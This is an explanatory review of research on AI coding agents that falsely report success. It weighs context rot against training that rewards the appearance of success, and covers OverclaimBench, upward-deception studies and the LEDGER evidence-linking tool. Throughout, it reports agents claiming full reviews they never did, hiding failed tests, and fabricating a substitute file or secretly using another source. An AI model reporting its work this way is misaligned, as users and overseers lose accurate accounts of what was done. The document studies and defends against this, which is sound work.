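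Confabulated reports should therefore look normal when the plan worked and wrong when it didn't, which is the pattern Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe. But other causes would produce the same pattern. A plan is usually a list of what the user wants, so an agent trained to claim success would also report the planned steps as done. An agent might also use its plan as an outline for the summary, even if it could recall every departure from the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich write that their data can't show which explanation is right, or whether the reports were wrong about outcomes.

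If context rot causes the confabulation, reports should also drift more toward the plan when the agent departed from it longer ago or the transcript is longer. An agent that only wants to look successful has no such reason to misreport old events more often than recent ones.

### Missing data on length and age

None of the three studies breaks down its errors by session length or by the age of the misreported event. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used session length only as a control and found that the number of turns did not predict omission. They did not test whether the drift was stronger in longer sessions.

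The nearest substitute for a direct test of session length is Tang and colleagues' comparison of command-line sessions, which had a median of five user messages, with editor sessions, which had a median of three. Misreports made up a larger share of complaints in command-line sessions, but users of those sessions made fewer complaints of any kind per message. Combining the figures gives roughly 1.4 complaints about misreports per 100 user messages in command-line sessions and 2.7 in editor sessions. This is weak evidence against an effect of length, because the two groups also used different agents and had different tasks, and one command-line message can start much more work.

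A breakdown by length would also be hard to interpret, because harder tasks produce longer sessions. Comparing claims within the same report would avoid this problem. FaithDetector already returns the evidence for each claim, so researchers could measure how many tokens separate that evidence from the report. If context rot contributes to these errors, claims about older events should be wrong more often than claims about recent ones.

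Another gap in the complaint data is that users challenge only what they notice. A feature that doesn't work is much easier to notice than a wrong statement about a command the agent ran an hour earlier, so the 3.8% share for action history may be too low. The random sample of 435 reports avoids this problem because the researchers checked reports that nobody had challenged, but Yang and colleagues don't break down those errors by type.

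The three studies also share data, so they provide less independent evidence than three separate studies would. Yang and colleagues took their 339 claims from complaints that Tang and colleagues had already labelled, and the plan-drift study uses the same collection of sessions. Claude Code accounts for 82.9% of the sessions in the plan-drift study, so a pattern specific to Claude Code could appear in all three sets of results.

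Even with a complete log, researchers can't tell why a claim was false. Written reasoning could sometimes help, but only 11.5% of the sessions in the plan-drift study include any, and the typical entry is 40 characters long. To separate the possible causes, researchers need controlled tests such as OverclaimBench, where they don't have to infer the cause from the log alone.

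## Experiments that separate failed recall from other causes of false reports

An experimenter could test whether distance made the agent lose track of the failed test at turn 70 by placing such a failure early, midway or late in otherwise similar runs, or by padding the transcript to different lengths. The experimenter would then score the agent's final report from each run. A search of recent papers found no study that does this. Recall tests vary length or position but end by asking the model a question rather than having it write a report, and studies of agents' reports don't control length or position.

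In the closest experiment, *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) studied agents' progress reports on τ²-bench, a test in which an agent helps a simulated customer. They told agents to end every message with one of four tags: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. They determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation and reading the state of the simulated system.

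On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right tag in 91% to 99% of messages before acting and 87% to 89% after finishing, but in only 6% to 12% of messages between those stages. Accuracy fell in the middle of the task, whereas a lost-in-the-middle curve shows it falling for information in the middle of the context. Accuracy recovered at the end, when the conversation was longest. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags were for a stage before any action, so these agents mostly understated their progress.

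Wang and colleagues also scripted conversations so that they could ask for a tag at a chosen stage. Telling the model the true stage closed at most about a sixth of the gap between the intermediate stages and the end. In many failures, the model left out the tag or called a tool instead of reporting, which better recall would not prevent.

Withdrawing a tool the agent needed and assigning the unfinished step to another system had a much larger effect, raising false claims of completion from 6.2% to 64.4%. Some of these agents may have meant that their own part was finished. Still, what an agent expects to happen next can greatly change its report even when its past work is the same.

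### What failed recall predicts

Suppose a transcript contains a failed test. Let $r$ be the chance that the model uses this fact when it writes the report, $g$ the chance that it claims success if it doesn't use the fact, and $s$ the chance that it claims success even though it does. The chance of a false report is then

$$P = (1-r)\,g + r\,s.$$

Context rot lowers $r$, while training that rewards claims of success raises $s$ and perhaps $g$. Counting false reports measures only $P$, which can be the same for very different agents. An agent that uses the fact 60% of the time, never misreports it when it does, and otherwise guesses success 90% of the time has a false-report rate of 36%. An agent that always uses the fact but misreports it 36% of the time has the same rate.

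Only the first agent's reports should become less accurate as the transcript grows or as the failure moves to a place where the model recalls it poorly. Its reports should also improve when the harness shows the failed result again just before the report, because this brings $r$ close to 1 and leaves $s$ as the only remaining factor. Its mistakes should be results that seemed likely, since it fills gaps in its recall with what it expects.

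Each prediction needs a control. Longer runs tend to involve harder tasks, and showing an agent the evidence again might discourage it from contradicting that evidence as well as help it recall. Errors that follow expectation can also occur in a short context. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave a model a single file containing a flawed mathematical proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In runs where it approved the proof, the model described the proof it would expect to see instead of the one in the file. It restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, and it claimed that every step had a justification, though the faulty step had none.

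### Why flattering errors prove little

Most of the disputed claims that Yang and colleagues examined in real sessions overstated success. Forgetting can produce this pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't prove an attempt to look good.

Suppose an agent runs 20 checks, of which 18 pass, and has a 0.3 probability of forgetting each result before it writes its report. If it assumes that every forgotten check passed, since most checks did, it will be right about the forgotten passes and wrong about the forgotten failures. It will make 0.6 errors per report on average, and each error will make the results look better than they were. If it forgets both failures, it will report that all checks passed.

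The result depends on how the agent guesses. If it instead guessed "passed" 90% of the time and "failed" 10% of the time, matching the true proportions, the errors would balance. With $N$ checks, a forgetting rate of $m$ and a share $q$ that passed, the expected numbers of errors in the two directions are

$$\underbrace{mN(1-q)\,q}_{\text{failures reported as passes}} = \underbrace{mNq\,(1-q)}_{\text{passes reported as failures}},$$

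or 0.54 of each in this example. A language model that writes the likeliest sentence is closer to the agent that always guesses "passed".

Such guessing could produce some of the false claims found in real reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a case where an agent said it had pushed its changes to a remote repository, when the log showed edits and a status check but no push. In another, the agent said it had created a pull request, though it had only inspected an automated build and read some files. Both claims describe a usual last step of the job. The researchers suggest that the agents may have believed they had reached these results.

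Comparing runs where most checks succeed with runs where most fail could separate guessing from a bias toward success. This is a proposal, not a published experiment. An agent would install a program on 20 computers, with one attempt on each, and then list every result. In one version, 18 installations would succeed, and in the other, 18 would fail for reasons the agent can't fix. The two transcripts would be equally long, with the two unusual results in the same places.

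| What the agent does | Errors when 18 succeed | Errors when 18 fail | If the results appear again near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets, and guesses the usual result of this run | Failures reported as successes | Successes reported as failures | Errors fall |
| Forgets, and assumes that installations usually work | Failures reported as successes | Failures reported as successes | Errors fall |
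| Recalls the results, but claims success | Failures reported as successes | Failures reported as successes | Little change |

Reversing the odds would identify the first kind of agent but couldn't tell the other two apart, because a model may have learned in training that installations usually work. The experimenter would also need to repeat the results near the end of the log or vary where they appear in it. The experimenter could also tell some agents that the same log records another agent's work, which would give them less reason to make it look successful.

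Agents sometimes make errors that understate their own success. In Wang and colleagues' telecom tasks, GPT-6 Astra chose the right tag in only 48.1% of the messages it sent after completing the task, and every wrong tag named an earlier stage. That figure ignores a formatting error that would otherwise have reduced the score to zero. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that move around and handle objects, one model reached its goal in 399 episodes but never reported success in 201 of them, where it mostly kept navigating instead.

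The same study found agents that falsely reported success after making no progress. It did not determine whether they misjudged the situation or reported success just to end the episode. The second explanation requires neither failed recall nor a wish to look good.

### Twelve models that reviewed files

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to test whether agents truthfully report which files they have read. Nothing stood in the agents' way, since the tools worked and every file was available. The researchers gave each agent a folder and asked for a one-page brief, including an account of how it had scoped its review. They also planted defects in some of the files. The five tasks, with the number of tokens in all the files of each folder, were:

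| Task | Files that counted | Planted defects | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | 17,381 |
| Review of a cloud infrastructure setup | 100 | 1 | 53,616 |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | 99,792 |
| Plan for a software team's next sprint | 519 | 3 | 133,374 |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | 380,878 |

Eight commercial models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks.

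The researchers counted a file as covered if at least one line found only in that file had entered the agent's context. This standard is generous, because one such line in a search result would be enough to cover a 200-line file. If a run missed any file, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the list of missed files with the agent's report and classified the run by whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or explicitly claimed to have read everything.

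| Model | Runs | Incomplete | Admitted gap | Left gap unmentioned | Claimed full review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |
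| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| All | 1,140 | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80.4% |

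Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those incomplete runs were misleading, either because the agent made an explicit claim or because its report left out the gap. Only the 409 explicit claims (52.8% of incomplete runs) count as false reports here, because leaving out a gap doesn't contradict the transcript.

In one release check, Claude Opus 5 claimed to have read all 221 files, "not a sample", but it had never opened 46 of them. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" in the same folder. This was true, but compiling a file does not put its text in the agent's context, and the agent had not read 85 of the files. In a proof review, by contrast, Claude Opus 5 listed how many proofs it had read from each group and said the main gap in its account was the 113 proofs it had not read in one group.

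The false claims also hid poor work. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

The classification seems stable. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged each incomplete run eight more times, it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of runs. Repeating the judgement can't reveal an error the judge makes consistently, but the list of unread files came directly from the transcript.

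The rates apply to demanding reviews, not to coding work in general. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. They chose large folders with scattered evidence partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce overclaims.

### Does length explain the false reviews?

Smyth and colleagues checked that every folder would fit in each commercial model's context window. The largest folder would fill 76% of the smallest window, Grok-4.6's, which holds 500,000 tokens. The other commercial models have windows of 922,000 to about 1.05 million tokens. So when agents skipped files, it was not because the folder was too large to fit.

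The check's main limitation is that it can't rule out context rot, which can occur even when a transcript fits in the context window. It also counts only the files, not the agent's instructions, reasoning or repeated reads, and a harness may compact a transcript well before the window is full. For the open-weight models, the researchers say they can't rule out an effect of context limits.

Stronger evidence against context rot is that agents that had read less than a tenth of the text claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Agents that have read little usually have shorter transcripts and less to keep track of, so if context rot caused most of the false claims, these agents should make them less often.

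Individual runs show this more clearly. In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 covered 41 of 100 files but claimed to have read the full source. It had read 42% of the lines, or roughly 7,000 tokens of code. In a proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 covered one of 240 proofs but claimed to have read them all in full. It could have avoided that claim just by noticing that it had opened almost none of them.

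The flat rate is still a rough test. Smyth and colleagues don't give the figures behind it, and the same share of a folder can be a very different length in different tasks. A tenth of the proof collection is about 38,000 tokens, more than twice the length of the whole security audit, so combining the tasks partly mixes short and long transcripts. Comparing rates within each task would be better.

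Equal rates could also have different causes. An agent that has read 220 of 221 files may have lost count, because nothing in the transcript marks the missing file. It would have to compare the folder's list with everything it had opened, which is the kind of tracking that models do badly on long transcripts. This explanation doesn't fit the agent that opened one proof. Context rot may therefore contribute to false claims in nearly complete reviews, but it can't be the main cause across all reviews unless something else happens to produce false claims at the same rate in the short ones.

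In a second experiment, six models repeated the same five tasks, 600 times with subagents forbidden and 600 times with subagents required. As in the search experiments, handing work to subagents probably left less text in the main agent's context.

Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. Among incomplete reviews, the share that explicitly claimed to be full fell from 60.5% to 50.3%, but the total share with misleading reports of either kind rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. If a crowded context were the main problem, the misleading share should have fallen. However, an agent that relies on subagents may never learn which files they skipped, and the reviews that stayed incomplete may have been unusual. The runs without subagents are easier to interpret because the main agent made every file request itself. In those runs, about four out of five incomplete reviews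 were still misleading.

When all the lines needed to identify a planted defect had entered the context of an agent or its subagents, the report mentioned the defect 83.2% of the time. The remaining 16.8% could include recall failures, defects that an agent read but didn't recognise, and findings that a subagent didn't pass on.

### Rewards, obstacles and discarded reasoning

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of success. If graders can't distinguish a convincing summary from finished work, an honest report of a gap may earn a lower score. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models nearly always did the work they reported. In that case, a model that had learned to claim completion would have behaved like one that had learned to do the work until a task became tedious enough to reveal the difference.

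OverclaimBench doesn't test either idea, but a training failure of this kind would explain why models claim a full review about as often after reading a little as after reading a lot. A model with this failure has a high $s$, which doesn't have to depend on length.

OpenAI has given some support to the first idea. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. The training may have helped with impossible tasks but not with tedious ones that can be completed.

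In 2025, Transluce investigated a pre-release version of o3 and documented cases where the model claimed to have taken actions it hadn't. One suggested cause was discarded reasoning. If a user asks how the model got its answer after the system has dropped that reasoning, the model may invent an account. This looks like forgetting, but a shorter transcript wouldn't help, because the reasoning is no longer in the context. Discarded reasoning is also compatible with OpenAI's explanation, since training may have taught the model to give a confident account when it could have said that the reasoning was gone.

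Recent system cards, in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks, treat false reports as separate from ordinary factual error. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims, and the Opus 5 card says the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. When an agent passes on a subagent's claim unverified, the contradicting fact may never have entered the main agent's context. This could explain some of Claude Sonnet 5's false reviews, since it used subagents in 61 of its 100 ordinary runs, but not those by Claude Opus 5 or the GPT-5.6 models, which used none in theirs.

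Agents may conceal obstacles that block their task. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents broken tools, missing files or misleading substitutes. In ten runs they selected as examples, the logs often contained an explicit sign of failure, such as "Dose found: None", followed by a confident answer. Some agents secretly used a different source. Others created a false report, then read and analysed it as if it were the missing file.

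In those cases the failed search came shortly before the answer, so distance in the context is an unlikely explanation. Failed recall is also a poor explanation for an agent writing a replacement for a missing file, because that takes several actions in response to the file being missing. But hand-picked runs show only that such behaviour occurs. An agent that answers confidently after an empty result may also be guessing, as search agents sometimes do when they have noted in their reasoning that a condition is unmet.

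*AgentDecept* (2026) covers a broader set of cases, with 477 task versions that put an agent under pressure and matched versions that do not. Across nine models, deceptive reports were concentrated in cases with orders from an authority or with corrupted tools and files. Longer runs did not consistently contain more deception, whereas context rot would predict a steady rise with length. This comparison can't isolate the effect of length, because run length depended partly on the agents.

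### Asking for the record and showing it again

A direct question can show whether an agent is able to use a fact that its report omits. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents work on 37 bugs in four stages: investigating, writing a fix, running tests and assessing the remaining risk. After each stage, the researchers copied the session and asked the copy what had happened so far. The copies used no tools, so they couldn't look anything up.

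The agents answered 93.6% of 4,799 questions correctly. Another model scored 92.7% when it read the full record, but 52.0% when it read only the user's instructions and the agents' reports. In one run on the web framework Django, the agent found that a password change could crash the site when certain users returned on another device, but it never mentioned the conditions for the crash in its reports.

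Failure to recall facts when asked can't explain most of this gap. The agents may recall some facts only when asked, or they may have chosen to leave them out. Many of the details may also not belong in a report. But the reports could have included more. When a model with access to the full record rewrote them at about the same length, readers' scores rose from 67.2% to 75.5% on the subset tested.

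These runs were probably far shorter than the 150-turn coding run, since their visible terminal output averaged only about 25,000 characters. Agents might answer fewer direct questions correctly after 150,000 tokens. The study measured missing information, and an incomplete report is not necessarily false.

Showing the agent its record again tests the second prediction of failed recall. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) showed agents an accurate log of their actions before the agents reported. The rate of one kind of false report fell only from 80% to 71%. The drop should have been much larger if distance from the evidence had caused most of those reports.

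Recall may have failed more often than the size of the drop suggests. If the log made recall perfect, then $s = 0.71$ in the formula above. If agents also claimed success every time recall failed, the original rate of 80% would mean that recall had failed in about 31% of cases. In most of those cases, the agent would have made the false claim even if it had recalled the facts. Better recall could therefore prevent only a small share of false reports of this kind, even if recall failed fairly often.

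### Linking each claim to its evidence

A user who needs a reliable report doesn't have to know why agents write false ones. Software outside the agent can keep a record of the work and link each claim to its evidence. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that does this for Codex.

LEDGER runs alongside the agent and copies its messages, tool calls and results. Ordinary code sorts these into records that point back to the original transcript. A second model then groups related records into units, such as a command with its output, and groups the units into phases of the task. It also adds labelled links from a claim to the actions that support it, or from a change to the test that checked it. A reviewer can follow the links from a sentence in the final report back to the original output.

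In one demonstration, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python graph library, and the first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and a test for it, and ran the tests again. In its final message, the agent mentioned one successful test run, but LEDGER's links let a reviewer see which run had tested which part of the code.

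In the coding run, the reviewer could trace the false claim "all tests pass" back to the failed result at turn 70 and find no later run of the test suite. The link would be equally useful whether the agent had forgotten the failure, lost it in a summary or chosen to hide it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest a similar safeguard, in which an interface could link each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it and flag claims with no such action in the log.

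Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER on two sessions but did not measure whether it helps people catch false reports. The model that builds the links can group records wrongly or miss a connection, so the interface keeps the original records for reviewers to check. If a harness had cut the failed test from the output before saving it, LEDGER would have no record of the failure to link to, and the reviewer would need to rerun the tests.
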